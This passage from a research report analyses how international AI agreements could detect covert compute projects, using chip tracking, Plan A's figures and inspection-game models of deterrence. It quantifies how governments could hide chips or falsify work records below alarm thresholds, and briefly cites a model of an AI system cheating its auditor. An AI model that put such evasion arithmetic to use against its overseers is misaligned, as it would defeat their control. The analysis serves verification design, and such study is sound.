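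Who decides on the response also matters. Kelley says the IAEA has in effect lost its right to demand special inspections because it has used it only in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Bringing in more countries might not help much. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them directly.

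In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. Any formal estimate of how likely detection must be to deter cheating has to include the penalty for being caught, and North Korea's experience suggests that this penalty can be quite small.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Nuclear material leaves traces that chips do not. IAEA inspectors swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain after the equipment has gone. They found uranium particles at the Syrian site in 2008, even though Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. An empty data centre may still have its cooling equipment and power lines, but its dust would not show which chips it had held or what they had computed.

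Running chips are easier to notice in one respect, because they need much more electricity than stored plutonium, which needs none, or a small centrifuge plant, which needs fairly little. However, the power supply at Tarmiya became a clue only once inspectors had seen it from inside the site, and 234 H100e would need less than a quarter of a megawatt. Chips in storage draw no power, so a government could hide a reserve and switch it on later.

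A hidden stock of chips would wear out faster than one of plutonium, whose main isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years. If 10% of the chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, half would be gone in under seven years. The remaining chips would also fall further behind new hardware as chip design improved. An agreement that held for a decade could therefore outlast much of the compute hidden at its start, if it also kept new chips from being diverted to hidden stocks. Better training methods could offset some of this decline by getting more from each remaining chip.

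The clearest advantage of chips is that such leakage is easier to stop. Iraq got its undeclared uranium from Brazil, Niger, Portugal and its own phosphate rock, and uranium deposits are too common for inspectors to watch them all. By contrast, one company fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips, and three make the memory they need. Harack, Trager and colleagues also stress in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips, being physical, are easier to control than data or algorithms. But they expect a country watching from outside to learn only the broad outline of a rival's activities, such as its investment in computing or power. They judge that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

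Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would also have to reconstruct years of past sales, because companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 with no international register. The IAEA's inspectors faced a similar task in South Africa, which had destroyed most of its nuclear weapons records before they arrived. Kelley reports that the agency's accountants could still check the nuclear material, with difficulty, but that verifying what had happened to the weapons was beyond its normal abilities. His first lesson for future inspectors is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analysed. For chips, that would mean starting to preserve sales, shipping and maintenance records well before an agreement takes effect, and letting inspectors examine old hardware before its owners scrap it.

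## Models of how much a covert project could hide

Past programmes give a rough idea of how long governments can keep secrets, but not of how many chips they could hide. The most detailed attempt to estimate that number is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and nobody builds it until 2040. The group calls this Plan A. It recommends the agreement and predicts the consequences.

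Plan A lets declared compute keep growing, under audit, and requires companies to publish all their AI research. It relies on catching a covert project either when it diverts chips or later, while it is running. By 2040, lie detectors and monitoring that protects confidential data have improved enough for both governments to be very confident that no covert project exists. The group thinks a large one would probably be discovered even without these tools, but is less sure of that.

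### The 500,000 H100e in Plan A

One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. The world figure is plausible. If the stock reaches 40 to 60 million by the end of 2026, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 in each of the next two years to reach 200 million, which is slower than the growth Epoch AI expected for 2026.

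*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, puts chip tracking at 98.5%, which would leave 1.5% of chips untraced. The summary does not specify whose chips these are, and the hidden amount varies by more than a factor of ten depending on whose they are. The table applies the 1.5% to the scenario's world stock and to several guesses at China's part of it, based on China's shares at the end of 2025.

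| Whose chips | Stock at the start of 2029 (H100e) | 1.5% of the stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world's | 200 million | 3,000,000 |
| China's, at its official share (5.5%) | 11 million | 160,000 |
| China's, counting smuggled chips (8.7%) | 17 million | 260,000 |
| China's, counting smuggled and rented chips (13%) | 27 million | 400,000 |

For 500,000 H100e to be 1.5% of a national stock, the country would need about 33 million H100e, or a sixth of the world total. That is slightly more than any estimate of China's share in 2025. If the 1.5% referred to the world total, the covert project could have six times as many chips as it has in the branch. The 1.5% therefore makes most sense as a share of one country's chips, unless the branch is deliberately about an unusually small project.

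Both numbers are rough. If the untraced share of 33 million H100e were a third of 1.5%, the hidden stock would be about 170,000 H100e, and if it were three times 1.5%, the stock would be about 1.5 million. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, the day after the scenario came out, that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the future of AI and the best strategy for it.

Even 170,000 H100e at half speed would reach 10^27 operations in under five months, enough to break every training limit in the draft agreements. Plan A depends on the covert project being too slow to overtake everyone else before 2040, not on hidden compute being too small to break a limit.

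### How long the hidden chips would take to matter

Compute is a key driver of AI progress, and a covert project would have very little of it. In the scenario, about 100 million of the 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, 200 times what the covert project has. If 10% of the hidden chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, they would do about 3.3 million H100e-years of work between 2029 and 2040. The declared researchers would do that much in 12 days at their 2029 capacity.

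The comparison is less reassuring if the declared researchers pause. According to the same summary, Plan A has rapid growth in the early 2030s and then a pause in the mid-2030s, with models at the level of a human genius, so that researchers can work on AI safety. A covert project could use the pause, and any better algorithms developed during it, to catch up.

A rough model shows how much this matters. Assume that the declared side pauses at a level that took 200 times the covert project's compute to reach. The covert project then needs

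years to catch up = ln(200) ÷ ln(g × s),

where g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year and s is the share of hidden chips that survive each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to catch up, no chip failures | Years to catch up, 10% of chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 times | 13 | 18 |
| 1.3 times | 20 | 34 |

At the threefold yearly algorithmic improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the covert project catches up in about five years, roughly as long as the pause. Chip failures barely change this estimate. Catching up would take more than a decade only if algorithmic progress slowed to less than about 1.7-fold a year, or 1.9-fold with chip failures included. The gap could also be much smaller than 200-fold. If the best declared model had needed only a tenth of the declared research compute, the covert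 project could match it in about three years at the current rate of progress.

Catching up would not by itself give the project a decisive lead. It would still have far fewer chips to run its model on, and outsiders might notice if it used the model to build factories or weapons. But if a model at that level is dangerous in itself, the project would pose a serious danger once it matched the declared side.

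Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress and make AI more capable preferably by adding declared compute, partly so that fewer useful ideas reach a covert project. But because the plan makes research public, a covert project could use any progress that does happen. Readers raised this problem in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* soon after it was published. One argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading it. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, many published improvements would do little for a project with few chips, and the lower rows of the table would be more realistic.

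The first reader suggested placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other. Research secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups, but the US and Chinese governments are best able to run a large covert project.

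Newer evidence suggests that the compute required may be lower than Plan A supposes. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlighted a statement by Anthropic that its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including training after the main run. According to a reply to the post, this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but the most capable ones probably used more. Still, the covert project in Plan A could perform 10^26 operations in under five days. A single site of 10,000 H100e, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would take less than eight months.

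This weakens the idea, which backslashN attributes to Plan A, that publishing algorithms is safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. It does not refute the argument from relative compute, since the declared side would presumably be far ahead of 2026 models by the time it paused. A project that performs 10^26 operations would also need data and methods similar to Anthropic's to get the same model.

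Ordinary phones and computers are a less serious worry for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The essay reasonably concludes that even the Chinese government could not recruit so many devices in secret. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, a model of the same ability would need only about 1% or less after two years.

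### The case that large projects would be found

MIRI can't use Plan A's argument, because its draft treaty would stop the declared side from training large models. A covert project with 500,000 H100e could pass a limit of 10^24 operations in just over an hour and would soon have the most capable model in the world. MIRI's approach therefore depends much more on finding the project than Plan A does. However, the treaty's limits on research would reduce the number of new algorithms that reach a project inspectors missed.

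MIRI's case for detection is strongest for large projects, which need a lot of power, buildings and people. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. A project with 500,000 of them would need about 650 MW, or about 460 MW with the mix of chips in the largest data centres of late 2026. To keep every site to 10 MW, where satellites start to miss them, the project would have to spread its chips over 46 to 65 sites. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one.

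The sites would not be independent, since one government would choose the locations and hide all the sites in similar ways. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a military could plausibly power a large site off the grid. They cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year as the year before. At that pace, the power needed for a given amount of compute would fall by a factor of ten in five years, although only a project that could get new chips would benefit.

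This means that much of the detection depends on people. Scher and Thiergart list spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews among the ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. They rate these methods as highly feasible and available within a year, but that rating describes how soon governments could start using them, not how often they would succeed. The long delays in past cases are a reason for caution. A treaty that relies on espionage also relies on evidence that intelligence agencies may be unwilling to share.

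Nobody has replaced these judgements with measured detection rates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, including a group for covert projects, and ranks them by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden facilities is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits become stricter. Keeping registered chips from going missing does not get harder in the same way, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten do not go as far as saying that most research should go into detection, where progress may be harder.

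### How several weak methods combine

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, and think each could verify compliance alone if governments implemented it fully. Some of the checks they suggest would not rely on satellite detection. Inspectors could check building designs for hidden rooms and question implausible declarations, such as an AI company's claim that it used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

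If the layers are independent, the chance that all of them miss a project is the product of their separate chances of missing it. With four layers that each have a 50% chance of detecting a project, this is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

Four mediocre methods would together have a 94% chance of success. The figure falls considerably if the layers tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose half of all covert projects are good at hiding, so each layer has only a 20% chance of finding them, and the other half are careless, so each layer has an 80% chance. Each layer still finds 50% of projects on average, but the chance that all four miss a project is

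0.5 × 0.8^4 + 0.5 × 0.2^4 ≈ 21%.

Adding two more layers of the same kind would reduce the chance of missing a project to 13%, whereas a calculation that assumed the layers were independent would give less than 2%. Nearly all the projects still hidden would be the careful ones, which presumably matter most.

In practice, several layers could easily fail for the same reason. A false register would mislead both the people accounting for the world's chips and the inspectors counting them at a site. A government that controls the utilities, the police and the airspace can withhold power records, frighten whistleblowers and ground inspection aircraft all at once. Putting a data centre inside a steelworks makes both its heat and its electricity use harder to recognise.

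Layers can also help one another. For example, a tip can narrow a satellite search to one region, so the two together work better than their separate detection rates suggest. Splitting a project's training over many small clusters would make inspections much harder, but Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work.

Adding layers also increases false alarms if any single alarm counts as detection. If six independent layers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm for an honest country, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Requiring alarms from at least two layers would cut this to about 3%, but would miss projects that trigger only one.

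### What a search that finds nothing shows

A clean search makes a covert project less likely, but how much less depends on the quality of the search and on how likely a project was beforehand. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has a covert project, and a 70% chance that a search would find it if it existed. Out of 100 such countries, 20 would have projects and the search would miss six of them. The other 80 would be honest and, if there were no false alarms, would also produce a clean result. The chance that a country with a clean result has a project is therefore

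6 ÷ (6 + 80) ≈ 7%.

| Chance of a project before the search | After a clean search that finds 30% of projects | After one that finds 70% | After one that finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |

Analysts who start with 5% and 50% estimates of the probability that a covert project exists would still disagree widely after a good search found nothing. The starting estimate is largely a judgement about a government's intentions, which satellite images can't settle. This is a practical problem for rivals who distrust each other, because the same clean report could satisfy one of them while the other still sees a nearly one in four chance that it is being cheated.

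A second search that also found nothing would lower the 7% to about 2% if its errors were independent of the first search's. If it had the same blind spots, it would barely change the figure. Detection also becomes more likely over time, as more people learn the secret and equipment needs repair. At the rate of exposure suggested by past nuclear and biological programmes, the chance of detection would reach 70% after roughly seven to ten years.

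How much a clean search lowers the estimate also depends on the size of the hidden cluster. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100e and a 10% chance of hiding one of 1,000, and inspectors would find the large one 90% of the time and the small one 20% of the time. After a clean search, the chance of the large cluster falls to about 1%, but that of the small one falls only to 9%. This would be fairly reassuring if the agreement limited training runs to 10^27 operations, but not if the limit were 10^24, which the small cluster could easily exceed.

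### Why treaty models expect to trace chips that smugglers can hide

Probably less than half of smuggled compute has been discovered, while Plan A projects that auditors will trace 98.5% of chips. The percentages differ partly because the first is a share of violations and the second is a share of all chips, most of which nobody is trying to hide.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of compute had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of these, which leaves about 360,000 undiscovered, or about 1.8% of all AI compute sold worldwide. By this measure, even today's thinly staffed export controls seem to come close to Plan A's standard, although preventing a chip from being smuggled is different from knowing where it is.

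The undiscovered chips make up about 20% of China's own stock, counting official and smuggled compute together. A treaty would have to cut that hidden share by a factor of about 13 to reach Plan A's 1.5%. The 1.5% most likely refers to one country, so this is the better comparison, and it makes Plan A's figure look much more ambitious.

Most of the expected improvement comes from access. Under export controls, US officials try to follow chips into a country whose government has no duty to report them. Under Plan A, both governments would let auditors into registered sites, which the plan calls "whitesites". Once auditors can check serial numbers there, nearly all the uncertainty concerns the chips outside. Suppose they can account for 99.9% of chips at registered sites but find only a quarter of those elsewhere. If 2% of the country's chips are elsewhere, the untraced share is

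0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 75% ≈ 1.6%.

If 10% are elsewhere, the share rises to nearly 8%. Better inspection of registered sites would barely change either result. Both depend mainly on how many chips a government could keep off the register, and its best opportunity to do that would be just before the agreement started.

Early record-keeping could limit that opportunity. If manufacturers started recording the destination of every chip at the start of 2027, the records would cover 70% to 80% of the 200 million H100e in the scenario's 2029 stock. The remaining 40 to 60 million H100e would come from chips sold before then, and a covert project would need only about 1% of that to obtain its 500,000 H100e. These older chips would be slower and closer to wearing out, but a government with two years' warning of a deal could also set aside newer ones.

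The inspection tools may not be ready in time. The summary of Plan A gives one to two years for developing verification that does not require the parties to trust each other. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would make the inspectors' work easier in one respect, since any large AI cluster still running would be suspicious. But it would be very expensive, and it would end the growth in declared compute that Plan A relies on to keep a covert project behind.

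Access to a site also doesn't guarantee an accurate account of its work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute between research and other uses. They argue that basic reporting would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. This figure concerns the use of declared chips under a different proposal, so it does not belong in the estimate of untraced chips. An error of that size in the 100 million H100e that Plan A's declared researchers use would be 6 million H100e, twelve times the covert project's compute.

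## How likely detection must be to deter cheating

No verification regime can guarantee detection, but an imperfect one may still deter cheating. A government that would lose far more from being caught than it could gain from cheating may comply even if inspectors would probably miss the violation.

Let b be what a government gains by cheating undetected and c what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. If p is the detection probability, the average payoff from cheating is

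(1 − p) × b − p × c.

Cheating pays only while this is positive, which means while p is below the deterrence threshold

p* = b ÷ (b + c).

If b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%, which might apply to a small violation that would bring heavy sanctions. If b = 9 and c = 1, it is 9 ÷ 10 = 90%, which might apply to a covert project that could win a lasting military lead over rivals who respond weakly. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general.

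The value of c depends on what happens after detection. Iklé worried that a caught cheater might end up no worse off than without a treaty, in which case c could be close to zero and the threshold close to 100%. A government that could keep an illegally trained model after exposure would also be harder to deter. If it kept all of b and suffered c as a separate penalty, deterrence would require p to exceed b ÷ c. With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold would rise from 20% to 25%. With b = 9 and c = 1, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

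*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification of an agreement on superintelligence need not be perfect, because neither side ever needs complete confidence in the other. That is right as long as a cheater loses something by being caught, but the required chance of detection could still be 90%, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect detection that good. Another option is to reduce what a cheater can gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if a defector would find it hard to build a large lead. If the loss c stays at 1, cutting the gain b from 9 to 1 lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%.

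The relevant p is the probability of detecting the cheater's best route. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. A regime with a 95% chance of finding undeclared sites but only a 15% chance of noticing unreported work in declared ones would fail to deter a government whose threshold is 20%, unless the route that is easier to hide is also much more expensive or less useful.

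Deterrence depends on the potential cheater's own estimate of p rather than its true value. If inspectors would catch 40% of violations but a government believes the figure is 15%, it may cheat anyway. Intelligence agencies that hide how much they can detect may therefore deter fewer governments from cheating, even if secrecy helps them catch more of those that do.

Smuggling shows roughly how large penalties must be when detection is unlikely. Epoch AI assumes that 25% of smuggled compute has been exposed. If every smuggler had a 25% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be worth more than three times the profit to deter them.

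### When inspections are costly

The basic condition treats p as fixed, but inspectors choose how often to inspect based on how often they expect cheating. An inspection game models the decisions to inspect and to cheat together. In the example below, an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always stops a violation, while an undetected violation lowers it by 50. The government's payoffs are the same as before, with b = 1 and c = 4.

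| | Government complies | Government cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, government 0 | Inspector −1, government −4 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, government 0 | Inspector −50, government +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the government always complied, the inspector would save money by staying away, and the government would then start to cheat. The game has only one equilibrium, a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

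The inspector has to inspect 20% of the time, because that makes cheating and complying equally good for the government. The government has to cheat 2% of the time, because the inspector's expected loss from not inspecting is then 2% × 50 = 1, the same as the cost of an inspection.

Each side's probability therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the government's penalty to 8 cuts the inspection rate from 20% to 11% but leaves cheating at 2%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models an AI system and its auditor in a similar way, calls this the "paradox of penalties". In this equilibrium, cheating would fall only if inspections cost less or missed violations hurt the inspector more.

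Avenhaus applies a version of the game to ticket inspections in Munich. In equilibrium, the inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers without tickets is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, 2.5% would travel without a ticket, and fines would exactly cover costs. Avenhaus reports that Munich's inspection rate was close to the predicted rate, but that fines in 1997 covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly because regular fare dodgers learned to recognise them. A government would also study its inspectors, so its chance of being caught could be lower than the share of sites they visit.

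Most of the recent AI versions of the game concern domestic regulation. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), for example, an auditor decides how intensively to inspect, and an AI company decides how thoroughly to remove the influence of deleted data from its model. This game has the same basic structure as one between parties to a treaty, but a regulator can fine a company far more easily than one great power can punish another.

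### Whether certainty deters more than severity

Laboratory experiments only partly support the paradox of penalties, which implies that harsher punishment should not reduce cheating at all. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reports that inspectors in these experiments do inspect less when penalties rise, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Harsher penalties therefore seem to have some effect, at least at laboratory stakes.

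The basic condition gives a different prediction because it holds the inspection rate fixed. A higher penalty then always helps deter cheating, but the same proportional increase in detection probability helps more. Raising p by 10% lowers the average payoff from cheating by 0.1 × p × (b + c), while raising c by 10% lowers it by only 0.1 × p × c. Detection has the larger effect because it takes away the gain as well as imposing the penalty. With b = 1 and c = 4, raising p lowers the payoff 1.25 times as much as raising c by the same percentage. With b = 9 and c = 1, the reduction is ten times as large.

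This broadly agrees with research on ordinary crime, where the evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters people is more consistent than the evidence that longer sentences do. But unlike criminals, a government would decide whether to cheat only rarely, with expert advice, and with no experience of how often covert AI projects get caught. The findings are a reason to spend on detection before negotiating harsher sanctions, but they can't show what detection probability would be enough.

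### Spreading a few inspections over many months

A treaty would probably limit the number of inspections, so inspectors would have to decide when to use them. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, modelled this problem for arms control in 1962. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains and extends his model.

Dresher's game has n periods, such as months, and the inspector can inspect in m of them. The government can commit one violation and can count the inspections that remain. An inspection catches the violation only if both happen in the same period. The inspector scores 1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it and 0 if the government never commits one. The government's score is the negative of the inspector's.

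Let V(n, m) be the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as they can. The possible results of the current period are:

| | Government complies | Government violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | V(n − 1, m − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector waits | V(n − 1, m) | −1 |

If the government complies, the game continues with one period fewer. Solving for the mix of inspecting and waiting that leaves the government indifferent gives the recursion

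V(n, m) = [V(n − 1, m) + V(n − 1, m − 1)] ÷ [2 + V(n − 1, m) − V(n − 1, m − 1)].

The starting values are V(n, 0) = −1, since a government facing no more inspections can violate safely, and V(n, n) = 0, since it will not violate if the inspector can visit in every period. With two periods and one inspection,

V(2, 1) = (0 − 1) ÷ (2 + 0 + 1) = −1/3.

Dresher also found a direct formula. If C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n, then

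V(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

For two periods and one inspection, this again gives −1 ÷ (1 + 2) = −1/3. The inspector should visit in the first period only a third of the time, because using the inspection early leaves none for the second period.

The next table applies the formula to a year of 12 months.

| Inspections available | Average score for the inspector | Chance of inspecting in the first month |
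|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% |
| 3 | −0.55 | 22% |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% |
| 9 | −0.01 | 49% |

Adding inspections helps a lot at first. Going from three to six removes two thirds of the government's advantage. But the government keeps some advantage whenever there are fewer inspections than months, because it can wait for the inspections to run out. Dresher's scores set the penalty for being caught equal to the gain from cheating. If the penalty were four times the gain, six inspections would leave the government an average gain of about 0.008 instead of 0.18.

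The United States and Russia could each carry out 18 inspections a year, so each side could count how many the other had left. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency and use a public random draw to decide whether each inspection takes place, so that inspections would never run out.

Von Stengel's extension allows for several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts that together yield enough nuclear material for a bomb. An illicit training run is similar, since a half-trained model may be worth little. With three inspections in 12 months, a government that needs only one undetected month has an average gain of 0.55. The average gain falls to 0.28 if the government needs three undetected months before it gains anything, and to 0.07 if it needs six. These figures assume that a government caught before the final month loses only the project,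 so any additional penalty would reduce them.

The inspector's best plan is the same in all three cases if the penalty at each step is proportional to the reward at that step. Inspectors can therefore follow it without knowing how far a violation has progressed, which they wouldn't know in practice.

Dresher assumes that an inspection can catch only a violation that happens in the same period. This assumption suits unreported work in a declared data centre, if that work leaves no record. It is too pessimistic for an undeclared site, which would probably still be there the following month.

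### Announcing the odds but hiding the dates

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing its inspection probabilities. In the costly-inspection game without an announcement, the government cheats 2% of the time and the inspector loses 1 on average. If the inspector announces and commits to a 21% chance of inspection, just above the threshold, the government does better by always complying. Cheating then falls to zero, and the inspector's average loss falls to 0.21, the cost of the inspections.

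The benefit comes from committing to a published inspection rate. Without that commitment, once the inspector expects the government to comply, further inspections look like a waste of money, and a government that foresees this will start to cheat. An inspector bound to the published rate has to keep inspecting even though it expects to find nothing. Maschler's inspector uses a "roulette wheel" that the other side can check.

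Von Stengel finds the same advantage in Dresher's game when a caught violation also counts as a loss for the inspector, since the treaty failed to deter it. Suppose that loss is half as bad as missing a violation. With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's average score is −2/3 without an announcement and −1/3 with one. After an announcement, the government complies while the inspection remains and cheats only after the inspector has used it. The government's average gain is 1/3 either way.

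Inspectors can announce the probability of an inspection without revealing its date, and keeping the date hidden reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. Avenhaus describes a facility that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year, while the government's gain from a violation grows steadily until they find it. With no other inspection, deterrence requires a penalty worth a full year's gain. One additional, completely reliable inspection during the year cuts this to half a year's gain, even though the government knows when it has happened and can start cheating the next day. If the government can't tell when it has happened, a penalty worth 37% of a year's gain is enough.

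Sampling sealed work records from a data centre would fit this advice quite well, since the parties could publish what share of the records inspectors will re-run without revealing which ones.

### How false alarms raise the threshold

Real inspections produce uncertain evidence. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the problem as an extension of ordinary statistical testing, where errors come from chance, to cases where one party may also choose its behaviour to defeat the test.

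Avenhaus gives false alarms a cost to both sides. If an honest government has a probability α of facing a false alarm, and each one costs it f, then complying is worth −α × f instead of zero. The deterrence threshold rises to

p* = (b + α × f) ÷ (b + c).

The more serious difficulty is that p and α rise together when inspectors act on weaker evidence. Take a violation that shifts a measurement by one standard error, and let f = 0.5. With b = 1 and c = 4, inspectors can deter it with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. With b = 9 and c = 1, they would have to accuse honest governments about 70% of the time. No government would accept that, so the only remedies would be a better sensor, a smaller gain from cheating or a larger penalty.

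Avenhaus also finds that when false alarms are costly, complete compliance is no longer an equilibrium if the inspector decides in secret whether to verify. If the government always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop verifying. Announcing the rules solves this problem too. The inspector always verifies, publishes the false-alarm rate it will accept, and sets that rate just high enough to make compliance worthwhile.

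### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have studied a similar kind of cheater. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider parties who want to calculate something together without revealing their private data to one another. A covert adversary is a party that cheats unless it is likely to be caught. In *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), the other parties catch such a cheater with a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. Accepting some risk of undetected cheating allows much more efficient methods than trying to make cheating impossible.

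Cankaya's argument for checking only a sample of a data centre's work relies on this model. The model suits a government that wants to keep the benefits of a treaty while secretly breaking it, but not one that is ready to leave the treaty openly, because that government would lose little if it were exposed.

In the basic cryptographic model, the victim knows that the other party cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi later added a proof of cheating that any third party can check. A lack of proof would also be a problem under a treaty, since a country that can't show its evidence will find it harder to persuade others to impose sanctions. Evidence that outsiders can check would therefore raise c as well as p.

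Cankaya acknowledges that a government could build a copy of the verification equipment and practise against it in secret. It would then use only the attacks that worked, so a detection rate measured in open trials could be far too high. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer of the system at the same time, on every attempt.

Another objection is that a cheater can keep each violation small enough to pass as ordinary error. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested this with records of AI work that the checker could match only approximately. Confidently wrong answers to the original question passed in 26 of 29 trials when the checker re-ran the work once, and in 27 of 29 when it did so five times. With extra runs, the checker measured the difference between the answers more precisely, but the difference didn't get larger.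 If that difference is already below the alarm threshold, more sampling makes the false record more likely to pass.

How serious this is depends on how much compute can be hidden below the threshold. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, a 0.1% sample of hourly records contained about 24 innocent mismatches in 100 days. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off above roughly 32 mismatches. A government willing to accept a 20% chance of detection could therefore falsify about 4,000 records, if every false record failed to match when re-run. With chips running at half speed, that would hide about 7 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of the strictest proposed limit on training runs. Even a government willing to accept a 90% chance of detection could hide only about 3 × 10^22.

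Accounting for whole chips leaves far more room to cheat. If a world balance had a standard error of 1%, or 202,000 H100e, and the same 5% false-alarm rate, a government accepting a 20% chance of detection could withhold about 160,000 H100e. At half speed, these would pass 10^24 operations in under four hours and 10^27 in about five months. The objection is therefore serious for national and world totals, much weaker for work records, and weaker still where inspectors can require exact matches, as in Cankaya's re-runs.

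### Detection that comes too late

For a covert project with a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance of discovery within ten years is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

That looks high enough to deter a government with a threshold of 20%, but only if discovery comes before the project delivers its gain. A government that already has a decisive lead may be able to ignore the penalty. The table shows how large the penalty would have to be, as a multiple of the gain, depending on when the project delivers that gain.

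| Time until the project pays off | Chance of discovery before then | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3% | 34 times the gain |
| 1 year | 10% | 9 times |
| 2 years | 19% | 4.3 times |
| 5 years | 41% | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 65% | 0.5 times |

A 10% chance of detection per year is close to what the exposed nuclear and biological programmes suggest. At that rate, deterring a quick training run on chips that a government already has looks unrealistic, because the sanction would have to be 34 times as large as a large strategic gain, and no plausible sanction is. A project that needs five years to catch up with its rivals is much easier to deter. The figures are also too optimistic for a well-hidden site, because they are calculated as if each year's chance of detection were independent.

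### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines detection, timing and the response to cheating in one model. In the model, two countries pause frontier AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. Either country can secretly resume, but if the other finds out in time, it restarts too and the pause becomes a race.

In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if both race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7, and being caught in time costs 1.5, so

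p* = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%.

A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan therefore treats deterring cheating and stopping it as separate goals. In the model, cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone.

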